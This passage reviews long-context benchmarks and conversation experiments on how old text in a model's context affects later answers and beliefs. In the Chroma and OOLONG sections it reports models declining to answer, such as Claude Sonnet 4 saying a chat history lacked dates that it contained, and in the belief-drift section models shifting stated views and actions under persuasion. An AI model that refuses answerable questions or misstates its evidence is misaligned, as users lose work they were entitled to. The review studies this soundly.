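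The shorter inputs run from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, except for the last two models, where they run from 256,000 to 512,000.

The companies' test settings differ too much for small gaps between scores to be meaningful. Some of the longest problems exceeded Anthropic's million-token limit for customers, so Anthropic ran them on an internal set-up (leaving them out changed the score by less than a point). OpenAI reported its best result across effort levels, run in its research environment or through its public interface. The published test has only about a hundred problems in each length range, so a score near 75% can easily be off by several points, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are effectively tied. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the longer inputs, but both of its scores are close to what guessing among the needles would produce.

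AI Central compared Opus 4.6 with a Gemini score of 26.3%, which seems to belong to a different model from the one Context Arena tested. CodingFleet's *Context Window Lie* (2026) lists it as Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. Either way, Gemini scored about 50 points lower than Opus 4.6.

Large gaps between scores are meaningful, and nominal context length doesn't explain them. Every model with a score in the third column accepted about a million tokens, but the scores range from 18.5% to 96.3%. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) called this the most stringent long-context retrieval test. By early September, Astra was close to the maximum score, and Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long context. That looks right for this kind of retrieval. A rule of thumb such as CodingFleet's, that models reliably use only 50 to 65% of their advertised context,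 no longer fits a model that scores 96.3% in the top half of its window. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, so it doesn't show how Astra compares with those competitors.

### Why Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next Opus model did much worse on the test than its predecessor. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026) reports that scores fell from 78.3% to 32.2% near a million tokens, and from 91.9% to 59.2% in the range up to 256,000. The newer model may have had trouble reading distant text in general, or only with this test.

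In a public reply to questions about it, Boris Cherny (2026) of Anthropic wrote that the company had kept MRCR in the system card "for scientific honesty" but was phasing it out. He said the test stacks up distractors to trick the model, which "isn't how people actually use long context", and that Anthropic cares more about practical ability than about finding needles. He recommended GraphWalks instead and noted that Anthropic had already left MRCR out of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. CodingFleet describes the lower score as a deliberate trade-off for honesty, but this may misread Cherny, whose remark about honesty referred to publishing the score.

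Cherny gives a reason to care less about the fall, but doesn't explain what caused it. As Zvi Mowshowitz understands it in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Opus 4.6 got its score by using a very large budget of reasoning tokens. Opus 4.7 does not support such budgets and instead decides for itself how long to reason.

Opus 4.6 had a similar mode, in which it chose how much to reason. At maximum effort in this mode, it scored 93.0% on the shorter inputs, slightly more than with the fixed budget, so losing the fixed budget can't fully explain Opus 4.7's weak result. But Opus 4.7 may choose to reason much less than Opus 4.6 did on tedious searches, and Mowshowitz blames this for several of its other weak results.

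The new tokenizer may also have contributed. A conversation that took 750,000 tokens for Opus 4.6 takes about a million for Opus 4.7, so many of the longest problems would no longer fit in the window. That would not explain the 33-point fall on the shorter inputs, which fit easily.

GraphWalks gives better evidence about whether the model could still read distant text. The prompt lists the links of a large network whose nodes have random names. The model must then name every node that links to a given one (its parents), or every node exactly a certain number of steps away. Links to a node can be anywhere in the input, so a model that couldn't read distant text would miss many of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares the two older models on problems of about a million tokens:

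| Task at about a million tokens | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding parents | 48.6% | 56.6% |
| Finding nodes a set number of steps away | 16.3% | 40.3% |

(The earlier card gives Opus 4.6 38.7% on the second task, but that is the average of its scores at 256,000 tokens and at a million.)

Opus 4.7's MRCR score more than halved, but the model got better at using information scattered across a million tokens, so the drop is poor evidence that it had lost access to distant text. More likely, it had become worse at telling near-identical passages apart, or put less effort into doing so.

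Cherny's complaint about distractors is only partly fair. An agent that edits a file ten times has ten nearly identical versions of it in its context, and using the third when it needs the tenth is a real mistake. A user who loses their temper eight times also leaves eight similar messages, and MRCR roughly measures whether a model can tell such messages apart.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported results for GraphWalks but not MRCR. Other companies have also moved away from retrieval tests. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the main results tables for four flagship models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) and found none of the seven families of long-context tests they looked for, which included RULER and needle tests. All four tables featured coding and agent tests, which rarely show whether a model failed because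 it didn't read something far back in its context.

### Is the middle still the weak spot?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated Liu's experiment with eight newer models. They gave each model 20 documents, with the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last, and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. They measured bias as the difference between a model's scores at its best and worst positions. In 2023, that difference had been more than 20 points for GPT-3.5.

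| Model | Best minus worst position, English | Arabic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Most of the models still did best at the start or the end, but in English this U-shape was very shallow for the large ones. It may be even shallower than the table suggests, because some gap between the best and worst positions would appear by chance. With 500 questions, that gap could be about two points.

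The comparison with 2023 somewhat favors the newer models. Liu and colleagues chose wrong passages that a search system had ranked as relevant to the question, whereas Li and colleagues picked theirs at random from the same collection, which made them easier to dismiss. But the choice of passages can't explain why the smallest model in the 2026 test had three times GPT-5.2's difference in English, so larger models do seem to depend less on position.

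Reasoning before answering flattened the curve further. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In about two thirds of them, the model without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents or to pick out the most relevant one. So reasoning seems to help a model more with choosing between passages it has already read than with finding them.

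Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects with a harder test. They placed a school-level maths problem at the end or in the middle of inputs of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. When the surrounding text was other maths problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end of 64,000 tokens and 8% of those placed in the middle. Three of the four flagship models scored within 6 points of their end-of-input result when the problem was in the middle. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points.

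When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four flagship models did worse on a problem placed in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and the context length. At only 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% to 68%, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro from 100% to 44%. Putting a second copy of the problem at the end brought every model back to within 4 points of its normal score. A second copy in the middle usually helped less.

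These failures look like confusion about which problem to solve. Among the five older models in the study, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle were the correct answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. A model that solves a neighbouring problem has read the middle of the input well enough to do arithmetic with it. The experiment didn't test problems at the start, so we can't tell whether models do especially badly in the middle or do badly everywhere except the end. This matters for the insults, which are near the start. With 50 problems per condition, only the larger drops are reliable.

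In 2026, the middle penalty is therefore small in large models when the target is distinctive, but it can be severe when the target sits among similar items, even in a short input. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes earlier research in which the shape and size of position bias changed with the model, input length and task. One study it cites found that position made little difference in practical document search, because distracting passages also lose influence when they are in weak positions.

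None of these experiments went beyond 64,000 tokens. For longer inputs, the MRCR scores give a rough limit on how much worse a model does in the middle. If the requested poems are spread evenly through the conversation, Astra would score about 89% on the middle third even if every point it lost came from there. It therefore can't have a large middle penalty on this test. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives 35%, so its average score is compatible with a large penalty.

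### Reaching old text without being asked

The theory left open whether trained models could produce the attention gaps needed to pick out one passage among a million tokens. Astra copies out the right poem nearly every time from inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, so dilution doesn't prevent it from reading distant text, whatever mechanism it uses. If someone asked an agent built on Astra, at token 900,000, what the user had written after the first bug fix, it could very probably quote the insults.

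MRCR was not built to measure whether the insults would affect the agent when nobody asks about them. The final request in an MRCR problem names the form, topic and number of the piece to find. NoLiMa showed that older models performed much worse when the question used different words from the needle. A request to change a database gives even less of a cue, since it names a table and a column and doesn't ask about the user's behaviour.

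The best scores also come from models that could reason at length before answering. A reasoning model can list the heron poems one by one, count them and check its choice. An agent has a reason to do something similar when a user asks it to look back, but not when its next step is a routine edit such as renaming a column. If Mowshowitz is right about Opus 4.7, the amount of reasoning makes a large difference even when the model has a question to answer.

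Models that score high on MRCR could even be less influenced by the insults. To do well, a model must keep seven very similar poems, and everything else in the conversation, from affecting what it writes. A model that is good at this might also be good at keeping an old quarrel from affecting how it changes a database. But it might not be, because copying the wrong poem is an obvious error that training can correct, while a slightly more timid reply is hard to recognise as an error. The test can't show which is true because it scores only the copied text.

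These materials would be easy to adapt to test whether a distant event shapes a model's later attitudes. An experimenter could take the same million-token conversations, replace a poem with a hostile message, end with an unrelated request, and run a deletion test on the message. Most retrieval tests already control input length and needle depth, the two things such an experiment would need to vary.

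## Reasoning tests: how performance changes as the input grows

Reasoning tests measure whether a model can work something out from the text in its context, and on most of them scores fall as the input grows. A model that can quote an old insult may still be unable to say whether the user's anger tended to follow the agent's mistakes.

A score can fall for several reasons. The model may overlook the evidence, or find it and reason badly. It may run out of room to reason, or decline to answer. In many tests, the problem also gets harder as the input gets longer. These reasons have different implications for whether an old event still affects a model.

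### Chroma's experiments on context rot

In July 2025, Chroma published experiments with 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. This gives it a commercial interest in showing that long inputs make models perform worse, though it released its code so others can repeat the tests. In most experiments, the researchers kept the task the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text.

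One experiment varied how closely the needle matched the question. The researchers wrote eight needles for each of two questions, one of which asked what writing advice the author got from a college classmate. They then used software to score how close each needle was in meaning to its question. With short inputs, the better models found even the loosest matches. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for loose matches than for close ones. NoLiMa had found something similar, but most of its questions also required outside knowledge, which Chroma's did not. Moving the needle among 11 positions made no notable difference.

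Next, the researchers added distractors, sentences that resembled the needle but didn't answer the question. One gave a college professor's advice instead of a classmate's. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these drops grew as the input got longer. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one.

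Performance also depended on the filler. Among Paul Graham's essays, needles about search technology were easier to find than needles about writing, which blended in. Among research papers, the needle's topic made little difference, and two collections are too few to establish a general pattern. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the filler's sentences into random order, although one might expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma has no explanation for this. An agent's history is coherent, so tests with shuffled filler may overstate how well models can use old material in that history.

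For a more realistic test, the researchers used 306 questions about past conversations from a benchmark called LongMemEval. One was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. They gave the models either the whole chat history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, and reasoning before answering narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. On the gardening question, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history didn't give the dates, although it did.

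In the last experiment, models had to copy a string of 25 to 10,000 repeated words, such as "apple", with one odd word, such as "apples", somewhere in it. Accuracy fell with length even though copying requires no reasoning. Models put the odd word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning. Because the output grows with the input, a model copying a long string writes the later words after thousands of its own, and one mistake can lead to more. While copying 5,000 repetitions of "golden", Qwen3-8B started writing that it needed to "chill out" and might go to the beach. Researchers who measure attitudes by a model's wording should expect length and repetition alone to produce some odd or weary-sounding text, even when nobody has mistreated the model.

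### Finding evidence and using it

Chroma's tests don't show whether the models failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests finding and using evidence separately. The researchers split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between them. In one set of runs, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and got no credit if it made a mistake. In another, it had to solve the problem.

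Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly with 30,000 tokens of filler in its input, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24%. On a task that required adding three of fifty listed numbers, about 7,000 tokens of filler reduced its accuracy by more than half, while its recitation score fell by only 8%.

This doesn't quite prove that the model had the evidence available while solving the problem, because an instruction to recite tells the model exactly what to look for, whereas a model adding numbers has to look them up without being told to. Two further experiments help address this gap.

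In one experiment, the researchers put 30,000 tokens of blank space before the problem. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral 7B, another small model. The evidence and question had stayed together, so the blank tokens themselves must have interfered, perhaps by taking some of the model's attention.

In the other, they put filler between the evidence and the question but prevented the model from attending to it, so the filler couldn't compete for attention and only the distance remained. Llama lost 21 points on exam questions and 50 on programming. Oddly, it had lost only 19 points on programming when the filler was blank space it could attend to. Part of the loss may therefore come from the masking, since ordinary training never includes a gap of 30,000 positions with nothing in it. The result still agrees with An and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar distances make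 text harder to use.

Larger models were steadier. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the numbers perfectly even with 30,000 blank tokens inserted. On school maths problems, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. Claude lost 68 points on the exam questions, but two of the four rows of Claude results are identical to the last digit, so that table probably contains a mistake. Du and colleagues did not test recitation in these larger models, so they showed that performance falls despite good retrieval only for the two small models.

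Even some small models now seem to resist the effect. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 21 billion parameters, with similar padding. The model's rate of arithmetic mistakes stayed within four points up to 63,000 tokens. This result covers only one model and one kind of problem, but it shows that length does not always hurt reasoning.

Du and colleagues also found that models did better when they recited the evidence and then solved the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. On questions from RULER, with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, it raised GPT-4o's scores by at most 4 points. Something similar could happen to the insults by accident. If the agent quotes them in a progress note at token 880,000, they become recent text again and can affect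 the agent without it having to read across most of the window.

### Tests that get harder as they get longer

Many reasoning tests need evidence from all over the input, so a longer input means more work as well as more distance.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests aggregation, which means combining many small judgements into one answer. Half of the benchmark uses long lists of short texts, such as phone messages that may be spam, each with a date and a user ID. The model has to categorise each text and then answer a question about the whole list, such as which category is most common or whether spam increased after a certain date. An agent would have to do much the same to say how often a user had been hostile. The other half uses transcripts of people playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, with questions about things like dice rolls.

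Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. When the researchers wrote the correct category beside each text, scores rose by only 1 to 11 points. The models' main difficulty was therefore collecting and counting the texts rather than classifying them.

Many of the lost points came from questions that the models never answered. On 64% of the questions at 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit while still reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions at that length and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, so its total score was lower even though it got 52.8% of those right. In about a quarter of a sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the model considered whether the task was feasible.

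The scoring also penalises length. A numerical answer that is off by d scores 0.75^d points, so a 5% error scores 0.56 when the true count is 40 and the answer is 42, but only 0.003 when the true count is 400 and the answer is 420. A model with a good approximate grasp of a long input would therefore score close to zero on questions with large counts.

In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) joined real financial reports, property records and documents about universities into one input. A typical question is how many companies raised more cash from financing than from their operations. They extracted the figures into a table and computed the correct answers with a database query, so those answers don't depend on a model reading the whole input.

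| Model | Inputs of up to 128,000 tokens | Inputs of up to a million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.19% | 50.73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.81% | 37.31% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 71.02% | 11.63% |

A 30-point drop could occur without context rot, even if a model read each document just as well at a million tokens, because longer inputs contain more documents to misread. Every document has at least 10,240 tokens, and the inputs average 92,500 tokens in the shorter set and 905,000 in the longer one, so they hold at most about nine and 88 documents. A model that read the figures in each document correctly 97.6% of the time, and needed all of them to answer, would get about 80% of the questions right with nine documents and only 12% with 88. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than 12% on the long inputs. The calculation is crude, because many questions tolerate a mistake about one document.

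Lu and colleagues also tested a "memory agent", in which Gemini 2.5 Pro read the documents in pieces and kept updating a fixed-size memory, which is a carried record. At a million tokens it scored 44.95%, somewhat below the same model when given the whole text. A system that retrieved only the passages most similar to the question scored 17.38%. The memory agent can process texts longer than the model's context window, but its score fell to 11.13% at ten million tokens.

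GraphWalks, in which a model must find particular nodes in a network, has the same difficulty. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it found. A model that names three of the four correct nodes and one wrong node gets 75% on both, so its F1 is also 75%.

A longer GraphWalks prompt contains a bigger network, and a model that misses one link can miss every node beyond it. If A links to B, and B links to C and D, a model that overlooks the link from A to B will not find C or D from A. Chroma criticised the test because it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the larger network. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. CodingFleet gives GPT-5.5's scores at a million tokens as 45.4% for finding nodes a set number of steps away and 58.5% for finding parents, close to those of Opus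 4.7. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, which collects figures from the models' makers, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 80% on the first task, against an average of 35% for seven models. Those figures cover inputs above 128,000 tokens, so they aren't directly comparable with scores at a million.

### ATLAS: retrieval falls while in-context learning holds

Different tests use different models and lengths, which makes it hard to compare abilities. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) combines nine existing tests into a benchmark of 6,438 problems across eight dimensions. It reports results for 26 models at eight input lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million.

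| Dimension | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Reproduce one of eight similar pieces of writing (MRCR) |
| Aggregation | Answer questions about a whole list (OOLONG) |
| Reasoning | Follow links in a network (GraphWalks) |
| Question answering | Name the passages that answer a question |
| In-context learning | Label a new item after seeing many labelled examples |
| Code | Answer questions about a large code base and repair it |
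| Memory | Recall facts from a long conversation |
| Holistic assessment | Answer difficult questions about long documents |

Code problems start at 32,000 tokens, and the holistic problems keep their original lengths. For the other dimensions, the score is the area under the curve of accuracy against length, divided by the range of lengths:

AUC = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) · (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Here sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ. The formula averages the scores at each pair of neighbouring lengths and weights that average by the distance between the two lengths. The stretch from 512,000 tokens to a million is half of the full range, so it gets half of the weight.

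Huang and colleagues compute this score once for inputs up to 128,000 tokens and once for inputs up to a million. They average the first three dimensions into a "foundational" score and the next four into an "application" score, then take the harmonic mean of those two and the holistic score. A harmonic mean penalises uneven scores, so a model with 90, 90 and 30 gets 54 rather than the ordinary average of 70.

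The decay is the percentage by which the overall score drops when the range extends from 128,000 tokens to a million. It averaged 24.3% across the 26 models and varied from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning.

Those averages obscure large differences within models, most clearly in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its retrieval score fell from 84.96 to 49.67, but its in-context learning score over the full range was 98.32. Both retrieval scores are cumulative, so 49.67 is not its accuracy at a million tokens. Removing the part of the curve up to 128,000 tokens leaves an average of about 45.

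The decay figures need correcting because the researchers cut text from the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window. GPT-5.2 accepts about 400,000 tokens, so at a million it saw less than half of the text. Its retrieval score fell from 88.21 to 47.31 and its question-answering score from 74.87 to 30.51. The two lengths beyond its window, 512,000 and a million tokens, carry 63% of the weight in the lower scores. Those scores are evidence of what happens when a system deletes old text, but much weaker evidence of how GPT-5.2 uses old text it can see.

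Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sudden drops past 128,000 tokens reflect both real weakness and inputs too long for the model's context window. In their published scores, six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that accept about a million tokens had decays of 8.5% to 14.2%. The average of 24.3% therefore overstates the decay for such models.

The holistic score is the same in both calculations, which creates an opposite bias by making the overall decay look smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score fell by 12%, but its foundational score fell by 23%. Because Gemini accepts about a million tokens, truncation can't explain most of that drop. The model had trouble with distant text when the task depended on one particular passage.

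Models that reason before answering had lower decay as a group. Eleven of the fifteen stayed below 25%, while the models that don't reason first ranged from 19.8% to 60.5%. The two groups also differ in training and context window size, so reasoning may not be the cause.

### Many examples or a few nearby ones

The dilution formula predicts that a pattern spread over a million tokens keeps its influence, because a pattern that grows with the context keeps its share of attention. Gemini's 98.32 is consistent with this prediction, but ATLAS doesn't test it. Its longer inputs contain more labelled examples of the same kind, so the last few thousand tokens may already contain everything the model needs.

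GPT-5.2's results support this suspicion. It scored 97.96 on in-context learning over the full range even though the researchers had removed more than half of the examples from the longest inputs, so it didn't need the missing ones. GLM-5, whose window is also far below a million tokens, lost 80.6% of its question-answering score and none of its in-context learning score. A better test would put the informative examples only near the start and follow them with unrelated text, or change the labelling rule partway through and see which version the model follows.

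If nearby examples influence the agent most, rudeness that continues to the end of an episode should affect it, and so should an improvement in the user's behavior. In the insults case, the user calms down soon after token 20,000. By token 900,000, the nearest examples of the user's behavior are hundreds of civil messages, which could make the agent more likely to treat the user as civil.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn from examples whose patterns are specific to each input. In one task, the model sees how an invented conference organiser ranked earlier papers and has to rank new ones. In another, it reads a chess player's past games and predicts that player's next move. The patterns are noisy, so more examples should help.

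Some strong models improved at moderate lengths, but scores then declined as the input grew further. At 512,000 tokens, many leading models barely beat simple strategies such as guessing, especially at forecasting. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B failed to infer how market data related to later price movements. It checked two examples, concluded that the answer was always the last number in the data, and ignored the rest of the input.

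These results make it less likely that models weigh all the evidence in a long context evenly. A model may base its impression of a user on a few messages, even when hundreds are available. That impression would then depend more on which messages the model relies on than on how many are available, and a single vivid outburst might be one of the messages it relies on.

LEAPS also tests state tracking, such as following balls under cups as someone swaps the cups. The memory needed doesn't grow with the length of the game, so the task should be easy according to Schnabel and colleagues' theory. Yet leading models often did no better than simple strategies. One reason may be the number of things to track, since one failed answer had reached table 58. The researchers also told models not to use code and gave reasoning models 16,000 extra tokens, too few to write out every swap in the longest games.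 Keeping track of whether a user has been hostile takes far less memory, so a model that fails the cup game could still do it.

### Models released since September 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 are missing from all of these tests.

| Test | Published | Some of the newest models tested | Longest inputs, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Chroma's experiments | July 2025 | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 | Up to each model's window |
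| Du and colleagues | October 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 | 128,000 |
| OOLONG | November 2025, later updated | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 512,000 |
| CorpusQA | January 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million |
| ATLAS | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million |
| LEAPS | October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 | 512,000 |

LEAPS came out in October but tested only models from before September, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, which arrived in September, or Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), a November study of agents, does include Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but their contexts held only about 40,000 and 29,000 tokens at the end of a run.

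The retrieval results are probably the most out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop in ATLAS comes from MRCR, where GPT-6 Astra now scores close to the maximum. Reasoning over long inputs has also improved, as the rise in GraphWalks scores from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 showed. The newest models have probably improved further, but they may still count and compare distant evidence less reliably than they copy it.

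### What falling accuracy implies about old events

If a model's accuracy falls on questions about old text, it is less likely to be able to give a correct account of how a user behaved over a million tokens. The drop is much weaker evidence about whether the user's behaviour affects the model, because the model doesn't need an accurate record of that behaviour to be affected by it. A model that counts 420 hostile messages when there were 400 gets almost no credit under OOLONG's rules, but either number could make it equally guarded.

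Some of the lost accuracy is evidence that old text still influences models. Chroma's distractors were irrelevant to the correct answer but changed what the models wrote, which wouldn't have happened if the models had simply stopped using old text. An insult is also irrelevant to a database change, so the same weakness might let it affect the work. But the distractors closely resembled what the question asked for, and an insult doesn't resemble a request to rename a column.

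Length can also change behaviour by itself, which matters for any experiment on attitudes. Some models declined more questions or stopped before finishing their work when the input was long, even though nobody had been hostile to them. An agent that seems discouraged at token 900,000 might have been just as discouraged after 880,000 tokens of friendly conversation.

An experiment therefore has to compare a hostile event with a neutral one of the same size, at several lengths. Suppose, for illustration, that at token 50,000 an agent apologises in 12% of its replies after insults and 4% after neutral messages, and that at token 900,000 the figures are 15% and 14%. The effect of the insults would have shrunk from eight percentage points to one, while the added length would have raised the rate after neutral messages by ten points. Without the neutral comparison, the rise from 12% to 15% could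 be mistaken for a lasting and growing effect of the insults.

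## Conversation experiments: how accumulated text shifts beliefs and behaviour

A deletion test compares a model's behaviour with and without an old event in its context. The test can either keep the model's later replies or replace them too. Running both versions helps to distinguish whether the model is reading the old event directly or being influenced by it through those later replies.

### Removing an event and its consequences

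Suppose an agent gets a routine request at token 900,000, and the experimenter counts the apologies in its answer. Below are three versions of its transcript, with invented results. The first contains insults, which the second and third replace with a neutral message of the same length.

| Message at token 20,000 | Later replies come from | Answers with an apology |
|---|---|---:|
| Insults | The run with insults | 15% |
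| Neutral message | The run with insults | 13% |
| Neutral message | A run without insults | 5% |

The insults raise the rate by ten points in total. Removing just the insults lowers it by two points, and replacing the later replies as well lowers it by another eight, so most of the effect came through those replies.

A fourth transcript could keep the insults but use the replies from the civil run. If the rate were 12%, the insults could have a large effect without any relay, and the two routes would overlap. (Mixed transcripts are a little unnatural. An agent that seems to have apologised for nothing may behave oddly for that reason alone.)

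Cutting the insults also changes the internal states of all the later text, because the software recomputes them. With an open model, an experimenter can instead keep the text and block attention to the insults. If blocking only the final tokens from attending to the insults removes the effect, the model was attending to them directly. If the effect disappears only when all later tokens are blocked, it came through the internal states of the text in between.

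Varying the filler also helps separate direct reading from relay. A single 100,000-token command log contains no replies in which the agent could renew its apologetic tone, while 200 short exchanges of the same total length contain 200 such replies. Direct reading should depend mostly on the distance in tokens, and relay mostly on the replies.

None of the experiments below makes all of these comparisons, but several make one or two of them.

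### Beliefs after talking and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again.

In the conversation tasks, two models from different companies talked for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests on which they initially disagreed. Both models tried to convince each other in the debates, while only one did so in the persuasion runs, using an assigned technique such as presenting facts or encouraging empathy. There were 30 dilemmas and 30 safety requests, and each pair of models went through them three times.

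In the reading task, models read and summarised up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing. They answered questions on 51 political topics, such as gun control and the death penalty, before and after the task. In another version, the models researched the same material on the web.

| Task | Model | Stated answer changed | Action changed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Debate | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
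| Debate | Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with facts | GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Reading | Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Reading | GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Web research | Grok 4 | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Web research | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 9.9% |

After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 switched sides on slightly more than half of the questions. When it rated its agreement from 0 to 100 instead, its rating moved by an average of 29 points. These are large shifts, but the researchers had picked questions on which models disagree, and GPT-5 would probably change its mind less often about ordinary ones. The percentages also include any answers that would have changed if the researchers had asked twice without a debate.

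To measure actions, the researchers asked models what they would do or gave them tools that required a choice. In one scenario, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny each applicant. It denied an applicant with missing documents, and a second model judging its actions counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. A model with no opinion on immigration might have done the same because the rules required it.

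Actions changed along with stated beliefs, but the researchers call the two partly misaligned. In debates, Claude changed its actions more often than its stated answers. The choice of persuasion technique affected what models said but had no detectable effect on what they did. Even when stated beliefs and actions changed at similar rates, the changes could have been on different questions.

Stated beliefs shifted mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. The reading experiments compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of text. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. Progressive texts had their effect early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive and had less room to move.

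### Which text caused the shift

Geng and colleagues tested which parts of the reading mattered. For each political question, they found the 10 to 200 sentences closest to it in meaning. In one condition they blacked out those sentences, and in the other they gave the model only those sentences.

With the full conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on the topics chosen for this test. It still changed 83% with the closest 50 sentences blacked out, and 90% with the closest 200. The researchers conclude that the shift comes from the broader framing of the text rather than specific information about the topic.

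Their results support only part of this. Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read *only* the closest 50 sentences, so apparently either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text could produce the full shift alone. Each percentage is based on about 30 answers, so one answer changes it by about three points. Deletion tests in general can miss effects like this, because when several passages influence a model in the same direction, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though together they have a large effect.

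The models also wrote summaries of what they read, and the test doesn't separate the summary's influence from the original's. The test didn't cover the debates, so we don't know whether GPT-5 was responding to the other model's arguments or to its own concessions. The researchers measured every shift immediately after the task, and they say it is still unexplored whether the shifts last.

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) measured how a model behaves after the subject changes. A simulated user's messages became more personal over seven turns, then returned to small talk for four. Over those four turns, the model's behaviour moved closer to its behaviour in a conversation that had been small talk throughout. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining difference came from the personal messages themselves or from the recent conversation in general.

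### Models that follow their own earlier replies

Tasks with right and wrong answers provide better evidence for relay. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal each one piece by piece. In one, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that two melt every 15 minutes.

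Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the information was split across several messages than when the model got it all at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models given the same pieces in a single message still reached 95% of their normal score. Much of the loss came from inconsistency. The gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same problem more than doubled, while its best attempts got only 16% worse. Models tended to guess at an answer before they had all the facts and then build on the guess.

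One comparison comes close to a deletion test. At the end of some conversations, the user repeated all the pieces of the problem in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it received the same pieces in one message with no conversation before them. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the final message contained everything it needed.

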